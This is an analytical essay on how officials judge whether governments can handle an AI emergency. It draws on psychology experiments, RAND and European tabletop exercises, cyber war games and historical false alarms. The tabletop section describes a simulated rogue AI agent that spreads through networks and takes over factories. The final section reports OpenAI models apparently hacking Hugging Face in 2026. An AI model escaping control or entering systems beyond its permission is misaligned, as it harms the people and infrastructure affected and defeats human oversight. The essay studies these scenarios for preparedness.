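| 1 | 48 students in Canada | Simple and jargon-filled accounts of two obscure energy sources | Trust in the government agencies responsible was 6.3 out of 9 with jargon and 5.4 without |
| 2 | 46 students in Canada | Simple and complex accounts of a biofuel | Trust was 5.4 with the complex account and 4.5 with the simple one |
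| 3 | 163 American adults | Claims that the country had 40 or 240 years of oil left | People who found the subject complex were keener to avoid bad news, but clearly so only with the 40-year claim |
| 4 | 197 American adults | Simple and complex accounts of the economy | Among those hardest hit by the recession, the complex account reduced interest in negative and vague articles, but not in positive ones |
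| 5 | 58 Canadian adults | Simple and complex accounts of the economy | Trust was 4.9 with the complex account and 3.7 with the simple one, and the desire to avoid economic news was also stronger |

The last study tested the whole chain. Participants were given a list of 18 things they might do to get through the recession, such as growing food or shopping at thrift stores. Those who had read the complex account ticked about five, compared with seven for the others, and Shepherd and Kay took the lower number as a sign of helplessness. In their statistical model, helplessness led to dependence, dependence to trust, and trust to avoidance.

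The results are not very secure. Three of the studies had fewer than 60 participants, and several of the main effects only just reached statistical significance. In the last study, a model with the proposed order of events fit the data better than two alternatives, but this can't prove that trust caused the avoidance, because nobody varied trust directly. Kay had earlier reported a related finding that people who were made to feel a lack of control believed more strongly in a controlling God. When he and other researchers repeated that experiment in the United States and the Netherlands in 2018, they found no such effect.

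If the chain holds for military leaders, those who understand AI least will trust their governments most. The 111 practitioners surveyed, nearly all of whom had worked on AI, had a low opinion of their institutions, which fits this prediction, but the sample was skewed, so this is weak evidence. The theory also implies that a technical expert who uses jargon to brief a commander on an AI system might leave the commander more trusting and less inclined to ask questions, especially if the threat is urgent.

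A commander may well differ from a student. *On Social Stability and Social Change* lists four conditions in which people are prone to defend their institutions: when the system is under threat, when they depend on it, when they cannot leave it, and when they have little personal control. A commander in an AI emergency meets some of these. Personal control is harder to judge, because somebody with thousands of troops may feel powerful even if the troops are useless against software. The commander is also part of the government and knows its faults in detail. Where the theory applies, it is consistent with Janis and Mann's. They would expect a helpless commander to leave the decision to somebody else, and Shepherd and Kay would expect the commander to feel good about doing so.

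### How sure officials are

Researchers have much better evidence about how confident security officials are in their own judgement. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 officials for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). The officials came from more than 40 NATO allies and partners and were attending four military colleges in North America and Europe. Many were officers of about colonel rank, and others were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. More than 90% of most classes took part, so the results do not depend on a self-selected group of volunteers.

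Each official was given 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, answering either 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Officers and civilians were both overconfident, as were Americans and non-Americans.

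Friedman scored the officials with the Brier score, which squares the gap between a probability and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. An official who says 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. Since these statements were true 57% of the time, answering 90% scored an average of (0.57 × 0.01) + (0.43 × 0.81), or about 0.35. Answering 57% would have scored about 0.25. Across all the questions, 68% of officials scored worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. The statements they thought likelier were true more often, but their excessive certainty cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge.

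The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement they were asked about was true. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but over 280 questions of this kind they added up to 110%. A general who asks his staff how likely the crisis committee is to fail will therefore probably get a higher figure than one who asks how likely it is to succeed and subtracts the answer from 100. A sensible general would ask different people each version of the question.

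Overconfidence can strengthen trust in institutions as easily as it can strengthen doubt. In the invented crisis, where hardening was sure to work, the joint lockdown was worth recommending only if its chance of success was above about 91%. People who are wrong a quarter of the time when they feel certain cannot tell by intuition whether two governments have that high a chance of succeeding. A strong feeling that an institution is hopeless is also weak evidence that it is.

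Friedman found that this overconfidence can be partly corrected. Before the survey, some officials, chosen at random, read a short explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their Brier scores averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for the others, and almost all of the improvement came from being less certain. The improvement was modest, but the reading took only two minutes on average. A crisis team could read a similar explanation before its first meeting.

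Friedman's surveys measured quick, intuitive answers, and officials presumably try harder when lives are at stake. Careful work can turn overconfidence into underconfidence. David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that the analysts were underconfident. But a commander with an hour to decide is closer to the officials in Friedman's surveys than to an analyst with a week. Those officials were, if anything, more overconfident about the future than about current facts, although the forecasting questions may have been harder.

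### Numbers and words

Officials are often too sure of their judgements, but leaving numbers out of a briefing can hide how likely a plan is to succeed. Many agencies still leave them out. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its staff that it did not condone percentages for expressing likelihood in its reports. When General Stanley McChrystal asked President Barack Obama for 40,000 more troops for Afghanistan in 2009, he said they offered "the best prospect for success" but did not explain how good that prospect was. A commander who wanted to bypass a failing committee could make the same sort of argument and leave out the chance of success, which the president would most need to know.

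*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested the common fear that numbers make guesses look scientific and so encourage rash decisions. The participants were 407 officials at two American military colleges and 3,017 members of the public. Of the officials, 62% were serving US officers at about the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel. In one experiment, participants read about a proposed operation, such as a raid to rescue three aid workers held by ISIS. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be in the building, and others that there was a 65% chance they were. Participants then rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

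Members of the public were less willing to act when they saw percentages. Among the 199 officials at one college, percentages also lowered support for the raid from 5.3 to 4.5 and raised support for waiting from 3.1 to 4.1. Among 208 officials at the other college, who read about three different operations, the overall effect on support for acting was too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence that numbers encourage caution is therefore good for the public but only fair for officers. It is also unclear whether people weighed the risks better or merely distrusted the figures. In an AI emergency, more caution might mean waiting too long.

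In a second experiment, officials and members of the public estimated the chances that various statements were true, using either percentages or one of seven phrases, such as "very likely". Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse on average than those who used phrases, mainly because they chose more extreme answers. Other ways of converting the phrases into numbers for scoring reduced this gap to between 6% and 11%. Among the better-scoring half of participants, there was no clear difference between percentages and phrases.

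These results suggest that a president should get probability estimates from people who have practised making them. An untrained general pressed for a percentage on whether the cabinet will act in time may well give one that is too high or too low. Practice on such questions is also hard to get, because forecasters improve by learning how often they were right, and cabinets have not yet faced this kind of emergency.

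### Whether officers react like everyone else

The most thorough comparison of elites with the public is a 2022 paper by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer. He gathered 162 comparisons from studies in which researchers had run the same experiment on ordinary people and on elites, including politicians, civil servants and military officers. After correcting for the differences that so many comparisons would produce by chance, he found that the two groups reacted significantly differently in only 19, or about 12%. This seems to give good grounds for applying psychological findings about students to generals.

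Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, checked this and found that the main result held up reasonably well. When they removed comparisons that did not belong and combined similar ones, the share with a significant difference rose to 23%. The bigger problem they found was that most of the experiments had not measurably affected anybody. If a message changes nobody's mind, generals and students will look alike whether or not they think alike. Only 28 of the treatments had a significant effect on the public, and in 43% of those the elites reacted differently.

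That 43% is probably too high as a general estimate. Experiments chosen because they worked on the public are more likely to be ones in which chance exaggerated the effect, so elites will seem to differ from the public more than they do. Guntermann and Lenz also caution that 28 cases are too few for strong conclusions. Even so, 12% now looks too low, and a result from the public seems to be only a reasonable first guess about officers.

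The guess seems safer for some results than for others. Guntermann and Lenz separated experiments on well-established psychological biases from the rest. Before any correction for chance, elites and the public differed in 5 of the 24 cases that concerned such biases and in 27 of the other 66. Friedman's results fit this pattern, since officials at the National War College were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took the same survey. The guess may be less safe for political opinions. *Public and Expert Preferences in Survey Experiments in Foreign Policy* compared American citizens with State Department employees and found that the employees were more opposed to using force against other democracies and had stronger preferences about war and peace in general. Those employees were civilians, so officers might differ from them too.

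There is direct evidence of overconfidence in military officers, but its effect on their opinion of institutions has to be extrapolated. Evidence from officers partly supports the finding that using numbers makes people more cautious. Applying Witte's model or Shepherd and Kay's chain to generals requires much more extrapolation, because a career inside government might change how much a person trusts it. Research on threat rigidity is unsettled even for ordinary organisations.

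None of these experiments measured officers' trust in an institution to handle an AI threat, or varied that trust to see how their decisions changed. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, has surveyed fellow officers about their trust in AI-enabled weapons, but this differs from trust in a government to contain such weapons. Researchers could test the effect of institutional trust directly with a simple experiment. They could give officers the same account of a spreading AI system, except for one randomly varied paragraph saying that the national crisis committee had either handled its last exercise well or failed. They could then record which action the officers recommended, how much more information they requested, and whether they wanted to involve more people or fewer. The colleges that worked with Friedman already use surveys in their courses, so they could probably run this one too.

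## What officials did in simulated AI crises

Psychologists usually test one judgement at a time, but leaders in a crisis make many at once, among colleagues who disagree. Tabletop exercises, guided discussions in which participants play decision-makers in an invented crisis, come closer to those conditions. Several research groups have run them on AI emergencies since early 2025. Most of the players with government experience seem to have been civilians, and many others were analysts, so the results are better evidence of how policy specialists argue than of what serving commanders would do.

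### An attack that nobody can explain

In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, a simulated Principals Committee faces rogue AI agents. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each run took two hours, and the players did not have to prepare. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor, and an expert briefed the group. The players acted as cabinet members and had to recommend a course of action to the President.

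In the first turn, an attack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and the government does not know who or what is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack with nobody controlling them. The agents have spread through networks around the world and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

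Fifty people played across the four runs. Seventeen were current or former officials, some of them former deputy secretaries, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third group had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior, while the fourth had only officials. Smith and colleagues pooled the results, so readers cannot tell whether the officials argued differently from the analysts. They say "several military officials" took part but do not give a number.

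All four groups wanted to know who was responsible for the attack before they chose a response, because the United States could hardly prepare to fight China and ask for its help at the same time. If China was responsible, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to mobilise fast enough to stop China from moving in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks before the agent spread.

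The response to China conflicts with the other two, but those two are largely compatible, although Smith and colleagues describe all three as mutually incompatible. A coalition against terrorists could easily become a coalition against a rogue AI. The President could therefore call Beijing before knowing exactly who was responsible, as long as there was good reason to think that China was not behind the attack. Such evidence is still hard to get, because a state can conceal its role by working through criminals. Signs that the attack was also hurting China would help, but they would not be proof.

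The players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would sway them towards more aggressive responses and towards prevention, even if the preventive steps were disruptive. Those steps could include shutting down parts of the country's own infrastructure or using force against an enemy. The players' reasoning is understandable, since nothing they recommended could save the 26 people already dead. But it means leaders may favour the most drastic steps when they know least and might learn a lot by waiting a day.

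### Steps that did not depend on the cause

The players looked for no-regret actions, meaning steps worth taking whichever explanation of the crisis proved true. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and self-driving cars.

Strengthening defences and making plans are fairly safe, but isolating a data centre is safe only if nobody urgently needs what is in it. The players had no list of what each data centre held, so they could not tell which ones might contain hospital records, for example. They asked for better estimates of how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society. To decide which infrastructure to disconnect first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors,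 which was far too broad to help because it includes energy, finance, food and health care.

All four groups also questioned whether the United States could carry out a large shutdown, the step most likely to slow a rogue AI. This doubt is a serious problem for the no-regret actions. Many players thought existing capabilities would be inadequate for the first turn's attack, and that an effective response to the second turn's attack might be nearly impossible. The things they wanted cover all five tests of institutional adequacy.

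| Test | What players said was missing |
|---|---|
| Detection | Knowledge of which systems were vulnerable and whether more attacks were coming. The government would depend on network owners for much of this |
| Understanding | A way to analyse an AI model quickly, trace its origin or owner, and tell an accident from an attack |
| Timely decision | A response plan written before the crisis, and rules of engagement for AI agents |
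| Means and authority | Ways to shut down selected systems and attack a rogue AI, and backups for services such as finance, food and health care |
| Coordination | Working arrangements with companies, a back channel to China, and secure communications |

Every group wanted the back channel to China, and in the second turn all four recommended responses that required them to coordinate with companies, other governments and civil society. Only players in one group pointed out that AI agents that had spread this far would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks too. If they were right, the other groups were planning to coordinate over compromised networks.

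The players had trouble finding a proportionate way to fight back. Their ideas for attacking the rogue AI ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area and could cause much of the same damage as the AI. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy machines the country needed for its recovery.

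Smith and colleagues report that participants said very little about legal authority, although two groups raised civil rights when they considered building shutdown switches into products. This is surprising because many of the practitioners surveyed in 2026 saw the law as a major gap. The format may explain the difference, since people playing cabinet members for two hours can order a shutdown without hearing from a company's lawyers.

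### A race with China and an accidental pandemic

In RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise, there has been no attack, but American intelligence reports that China has begun a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI, and asks the government for help. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs. The players had to judge whether the technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to become much better at checking such claims.

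Players' advice depended heavily on their beliefs about AGI. Those who thought the threat to humanity mattered less than falling behind China wanted to hold China back or speed up American work. Those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China. Players also disagreed about whether the first country to achieve AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its normal processes.

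These players thought the normal processes were too slow for the change they expected AGI to bring, though they may not have thought the processes were otherwise bad. In this exercise, they used a forecast about technology to argue for bypassing the government's procedures. A president who hears such an argument from a general should ask how sure the general is of the forecast, since someone who expects slower change might see no reason to bypass the same procedures.

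In RAND's "Viral Uplift" exercise, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create, and it causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of the exercise with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and specialists. The players disagreed about whether AI merely worsens existing biological threats or changes them completely, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. They gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning.

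In Robot Insurgency, by contrast, players wanted attribution first. The difference probably comes from the first steps each crisis requires. Doctors can treat patients and officials can trace infections without knowing who made a virus, so a few days' warning is valuable. In Robot Insurgency, the first steps included deciding whether to treat China as an enemy, which depended on who was responsible.

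### Deciding whether it is a crisis

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. These officials had to decide whether they were in a crisis, unlike the American players, whose facilitator had already called a meeting of the Principals Committee. Because all the European players were policymakers, their exercises are better evidence about governments than the RAND runs full of analysts, but they are not evidence about commanders.

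The exercise, which RAND Europe developed with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila, was about misuse of AI, not loss of control. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the company that makes it. In the second turn, a competitor's model turns out to be just as capable, with few safety constraints. It is also open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. The government could put pressure on FlowGPT's maker, but it has no such leverage over people who have already downloaded the competitor's model.

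The players had no escalation thresholds, which are conditions agreed in advance that turn an incident into a crisis and trigger set powers or actions. As a result, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. The scenario was hard to classify because attacks on a hundred companies might be separate police matters or one national emergency, depending on how fast they come and what they damage.

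The U.S. Naval War College ran a game with private companies in 2017 to study when cyberattacks on infrastructure become a national security incident, according to War on the Rocks. The Obama administration had adopted a scale from 0 to 5 for the severity of cyber incidents in 2016. Such a scale suits a single large failure, even if nobody knows the cause, but it is less useful for a wave of small attacks that would each score low. For the FlowGPT crisis, a threshold based on total effects, such as the number of hospitals offline on the same day, would probably work better. If governments set it too low, though, a bad week of ordinary crime could trigger emergency powers.

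The European players found other reasons to doubt their own governments. They could not assess the model's risks independently, so they had to rely on what its developer chose to disclose. Nobody had assessed beforehand how vulnerable the country's infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so they did not know what to protect first. They also faced a conflict of interest that was absent from the American exercises. The state had promoted the developer as a national asset, and acting against it meant admitting a failure of oversight. This conflict might delay a government even if it had set thresholds for action, because ministers could argue that the incident did not quite meet them.

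Players in several of these exercises wanted a detailed plan, but one might not be possible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in April 2025. The exercise began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, and later added signs of foreign interference. One participant, Peter Huang, said that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, and that it seemed impossible to write one that covered them all. Planners may do better to settle questions that arise in many crises, such as who can order a data centre to disconnect.

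### Whether uncertainty slows leaders down

RAND's players said that uncertainty about further attacks would make them more aggressive, but cyber exercises suggest that uncertainty about the attacker makes leaders slower. The *Cyber ShockWave Report*, on a 2010 simulation in which former senior American officials dealt with a large cyberattack, named attribution as a particular difficulty in planning a response. The best recent evidence comes from *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, 2025), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It describes three games in which senior experts from government, industry and research acted as a Principals Committee after a deadly cyberattack on the United States. At the end, the researchers asked the players whether the country was at war.

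| Suspected attacker | Target | Deaths | Confidence in attribution | Players who said "at war" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Power grids in winter | A few, indirectly | Very low | 6 of 10 |
| China | A Chicago water plant | Tens | Low | 9 of 11 |
| Iran | The Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | 8 of 9 |

Harding and colleagues found that greater uncertainty about whether a government was responsible made responses slower and more tentative. In the Russia game, some players were willing to "jump the gun" and blame Moscow publicly, while others asked how they could justify retaliation to allies without better evidence. One player described the dilemma as having to "hurry up and wait". In the Iran game, where the attacker was known, players called for military strikes immediately.

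Doubt about the attacker was only one reason for delay. In the Russia game, players with cyber expertise said that the United States had no cyberattack ready to launch and would probably need weeks to prepare one. Even a president certain that Russia was responsible would have had to wait or respond by other means. The Iran game also had by far the most deaths and the weakest opponent, so the attacker's identity may have mattered less than it seems. Harding and colleagues acknowledge this and estimate that separating the effects would take 30 to 40 games.

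This does not really contradict RAND's finding, because the two sets of players were uncertain about different things. Many players in the CSIS games held back because they did not know whom to punish, while RAND's players did not know what would happen next and wanted to prevent it. The same leader can feel both pressures, and some of the CSIS players did, worrying that waiting too long would fail to deter another attack. Neither project measured which pressure is stronger. RAND's players only said that uncertainty would sway them, and neither project compared a group that was warned of further attacks with one that was not.

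Officials may blame an obvious suspect even when the technical evidence is weak. In the China game, the intelligence agencies had only low confidence that a group based in China had poisoned Chicago's water. But China was also blockading Taiwan and had disrupted American military communications, which seems to have reduced the players' doubts about who was responsible. Nine of the 11 said that the United States was at war, though mostly because of the combination of events rather than the poisoning alone. The players were right about China, which the game's designers had made the attacker, but they might well have drawn the same conclusion if an uncontrolled AI system had damaged the water plant that week. A commander trying to attribute an attack should ask how strong the technical evidence would look if nothing else were happening.

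CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a 2023 experiment using games in which 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience advised an imaginary nuclear power in a confrontation with another. The researchers randomly divided them into groups that knew how much AI the rival's forces used and groups that did not. Everything else was the same, and everyone knew who the attacker was.

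In the first round, the two groups of players did not differ significantly in how forcefully they responded overall, but those who knew less seemed to probe more. They chose moderate pressure 60% of the time, compared with 36% for the other group, and chose the mildest signals less than half as often. After the rival launched large conventional strikes, they also recommended stronger conventional strikes in return, hoping to end the crisis by escalating it.

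That last difference was statistically significant, but the researchers reported six comparisons, and the other five showed no significant difference. If the six comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result at the usual 5% level about a quarter of the time. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that leaders who do not understand a rival's AI will use more force once fighting has begun.

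### When a country's own AI kills by mistake

Unlike the earlier exercises, in which the danger came from outside the military, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested how experts respond when their own side's AI weapon goes wrong. The study compared people with language models, but the human results are useful by themselves. The 214 players had academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds and worked in 48 teams. Each team advised the President as a committee of deputy cabinet officials, together with the commander of American forces in the region.

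In one simulated crisis, Chinese militia boats were harassing an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near Taiwan, and the fleet's commander wanted permission to use a new AI defence system that could choose targets and fire without a person. Some teams heard that the system had assessed threats correctly 95–99% of the time in tests, while others heard 70–85%. Some teams heard that the crew was well trained on the system, while others heard that only part of the crew had any hands-on practice. Neither piece of information had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended.

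The President then authorises the system, whatever the teams have advised. Three days later the system fires on the militia boats and kills Chinese fishermen. Some teams learned that China's leader had privately said the time was right to take Taiwan. Others learned that China had called for calm and that American intelligence saw no new military deployments. This information affected how the teams responded.

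The teams seem to have paid more attention to what their rival wanted than to how reliable their own side was. Varying the information about training was the closest that any of these exercises came to a controlled test of whether institutional adequacy matters, and it made no visible difference. Experts may neglect such information even when they have it. But each comparison had only about 24 teams per side, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. The information also covered only one crew's training with one weapon, which is much narrower than a government's ability to manage a crisis.

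Of the teams that took aggressive steps in the first half of the simulation, 94% took aggressive steps in the second, compared with 65% of those that had first tried to calm the situation. The 65% figure needs to be read in light of how Lamparth and colleagues classified responses. They used "aggressive" very broadly and admit that their classification is subjective. In the second half, only diplomacy and economic incentives counted as calming, while gathering foreign intelligence counted as aggressive, so a thorough response would almost inevitably include a step classed as aggressive.

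### What an exercise can show

The nuclear researcher Peter Rautenbach argues that wargames produce more realistic data than surveys or interviews because players compete and their choices have consequences. His *Play to prevent* also distinguishes traditional military games from experimental ones, which simplify the rules and vary one thing at a time so that researchers can trace cause and effect. The games run by CSIS and by Lamparth and colleagues as experiments fit the experimental type. The RAND exercises, the European exercises and the CSIS cyber games do not, so they can suggest that uncertainty about the attacker changes what leaders advise, but not show by how much.

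By the time RAND published the first results, its team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, including one called "Cyber Surprise". Girven, one of the researchers, wrote that the goal was "not prediction but preparedness". RAND now reports hundreds of simulations on its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page. The three American series described here account for only 20 of them, so their results may not be typical of the rest.

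Smith and colleagues also chose the crisis, in which AI agents were responsible for the attack and had spread around the world within a week. The exercise is therefore no evidence that such an attack is likely or would spread that fast. Some of the funding came from donors who worry about catastrophic AI, such as Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, although RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

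RAND's notetakers were looking for key issues, missing capabilities and plans that needed writing, so they had less to record when a player thought the existing arrangements were sufficient. Players had no preparation, so they might also have called for plans that already existed, which a real cabinet member's staff would have known about. Exercises run this way will nearly always make a government look less adequate than it is, even if the players are right about most of the gaps.

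On 27 April 2026, the US Army brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for a half-day AI exercise with military leaders. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), the aim was to speed up the adoption of AI agents for cyber defence. An exercise designed for that purpose is unlikely to reveal much about what officers would do if those agents stopped following instructions.

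No exercise can reproduce the fear of a real emergency or the knowledge that a mistake could kill people. The players in Robot Insurgency knew the exercise would end after two hours. They also expected something dramatic to happen, while a real duty officer might mistake the first reports for a routine fault. These discussions therefore do not reliably show that a president would call Beijing or that a general would wait for attribution.

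The finding that plans are missing is more reliable, because someone can check it after the game. If former deputy secretaries cannot say who has the power to disconnect a data centre, an aide can look it up. RAND could also test whether attribution is as decisive as its players believed. Smith and colleagues have suggested rerunning Robot Insurgency with players who can quickly trace the attack. If those players still disagreed about what to do, attribution would have been only part of the problem.

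Problems seen in an exercise have sometimes recurred in a real crisis. In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services led "Crimson Contagion", a series of exercises about an imaginary influenza pandemic that began in China. Officials were confused about which federal agency was in charge, and states had trouble getting supplies. A draft report described these problems in October 2019. Within six months, many of the same problems had appeared in the US response to a real pandemic.

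## False alarms and the AI incidents of 2026

The players in those exercises knew that the attack was invented. On the morning of 9 November 1979, American officers saw warnings of an attack and could not be sure whether it was real. Screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for incoming missiles, showed a large Soviet strike on its way. So did screens in the Pentagon's command centre and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The false warning came from a training tape running on a computer that handled live warnings.

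Procedure required the officers to hold a conference call at one of three levels, depending on how serious the warning was. They held a second-level call; a third-level call would have included the President. While they talked, fighters took off, as did the plane from which the President would command a nuclear war, though the President was not aboard. But the officers could also ask the satellite and radar operators what their instruments had detected. None had detected a missile, and the alarm was over within minutes.

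All three headquarters showed the same attack because they took their data from NORAD's computer, so the second and third screens added no evidence, though the agreement must have looked like strong confirmation. The satellites and radars provided a real check. The satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines, the radars detect radio echoes, and a tape at NORAD could not affect either.

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, had much less information to check a warning against. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The system reported one missile launched from the United States, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were terrible, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard less than four weeks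 earlier. Petrov was instructed to report a launch to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to advise the country's leaders, but he reported a malfunction instead.

By his own account, Petrov had several reasons to think the alarm was false. His training had taught him to expect a huge American first strike, so an attack with only five missiles made no sense to him. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Staff who examined the satellite images could not see a missile. The ground radars showed nothing either, although missiles that far away would still have been below their horizon. He was never certain, and later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

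Popular accounts overstate the evidence when they credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. He controlled no missiles, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported an attack. Most of what outsiders know about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later, when he already knew he had been right.

Petrov distrusted one instrument, for reasons he could state, and he told his superiors what he thought. He did not conclude that the whole Soviet command was hopeless, or bypass it. He also believed that another officer on that shift might well have reported the warning as real. NORAD's officers depended less on this kind of luck, because they could check warnings against independent sensors. An institution with a built-in check is more adequate than one that needs the right person on duty, even if both reach the right answer.

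The US Air Force responded to the mistake by building a separate centre for tests, so that nobody would need to load a training tape on the live system again. But in June 1980 a faulty computer chip at NORAD caused another false alarm, and bomber crews started their engines.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

The officers in both cases had to judge how likely it was that an alarm meant an attack. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000. A warning system detects 95% of attacks, and it gives a false alarm on 1 in every 1,000 days without one. Over a million such days there would be about 100 attacks, and the system would detect 95 of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms. Only 95 of the roughly 1,095 alarms would be real, so the chance that any one of them is real is about 9%. As a formula:

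P(attack given alarm) = (0.95 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.087

The chance that a warning is real is surprisingly low for a system that sounds almost infallible. Attacks are so rare that even a small rate of false alarms produces about ten false warnings for every real one.

A second sensor helps a great deal if it does not share the first one's faults. With the same error rates, a second alarm would raise the chance of a real attack from 9% to about 99%, and no alarm from the second sensor would lower it to about 0.5%. NORAD's officers in 1979 were in the latter situation once they had called the satellite and radar operators and learned that their sensors showed no attack. If the second alarm comes from another screen connected to the same computer, the chance stays at 9%.

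The result also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If a political crisis had raised the chance of an attack that day to 1 in 100, the same single alarm would mean a 91% chance that the attack was real. An officer who expected war in September 1983 could therefore have done the calculation correctly and concluded that the satellite alarm was real.

Even a 9% chance of nuclear attack easily justifies more telephone calls, and probably getting a command aircraft into the air, but it would be a terrible reason to launch missiles.

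NORAD could at least have estimated its rate of false alarms. In 1980 the US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported that over 18 months the warning system had produced 147 false alarms serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way, and four that were more serious still. Nobody can calculate a comparable rate for new AI threats. Experts do not agree on the warning signs of loss of control, so there is no defined alarm whose failures can be counted. Nobody can measure how many real cases a detector would catch, because full loss of control has never happened. The probability of loss of control before any alarm is just as uncertain, as the wide spread of the surveyed practitioners' estimates suggests. Even a rate carefully measured on one AI model might be wrong for its replacement a few months later.

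A commander who cannot calculate how likely a warning is to be true can still ask the questions behind the calculation. If an AI company reports that one of its agents may be inside the telephone network, the commander should find out what else could produce that report, how often it does, and whether anyone outside the company has seen the agent with their own instruments. If a government committee and a military headquarters both believe the report because the same company told them, their agreement does not independently confirm it.

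### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The people who had to judge real warnings during the AI incidents of 2026 were mostly company staff and civilian officials, not military commanders. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. This was the first of the summer's serious cases. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the hack as inadvertent on OpenAI's part. In a report published on 26 August, OpenAI said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

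That admission suggests that there were signs before the hack, and that OpenAI could have prevented it by reacting to them sooner. The main problem therefore seems to have been that OpenAI didn't understand the signs, or didn't decide in time what to do about them, rather than that it missed them completely.

OpenAI could stop its own models without anyone's permission, and Hugging Face could defend its own computers without government approval. OpenAI still reacted too late, which is a reason to doubt that clear legal powers would solve most of the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute had equally simple authority in its July test, and used it quickly once staff noticed something was wrong.

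Attribution would have been much harder without OpenAI's help, because an AI model pursuing some task of its own looks like a criminal or a spy to the company whose systems it has entered. OpenAI told the public in the same month, which is a good result for coordination, and five weeks later it publicly criticised its own response. This openness deserves some credit, because AI companies, like the nuclear forces that Sagan studied, have reasons to keep quiet about their near-misses. But OpenAI was judging its own conduct and could choose what to emphasise.

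The government had no reliable way to hear about such an incident early. The Super Intelligence Force and its planned early-warning system did not yet exist. If a commander had faced an unexplained network failure that July, the best option would have been to telephone the AI companies one at a time.

Some technology and government leaders responded to the summer's breaches by renewing calls for curbs on AI, while others concentrated on defence. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the signatories of an open letter in late August expected AI models to carry out more attacks, and more complex ones, in the coming months. They also thought advances in AI were giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. If they are right about the attacks, defenders will have more alarms to sort through, including more caused by accidents.

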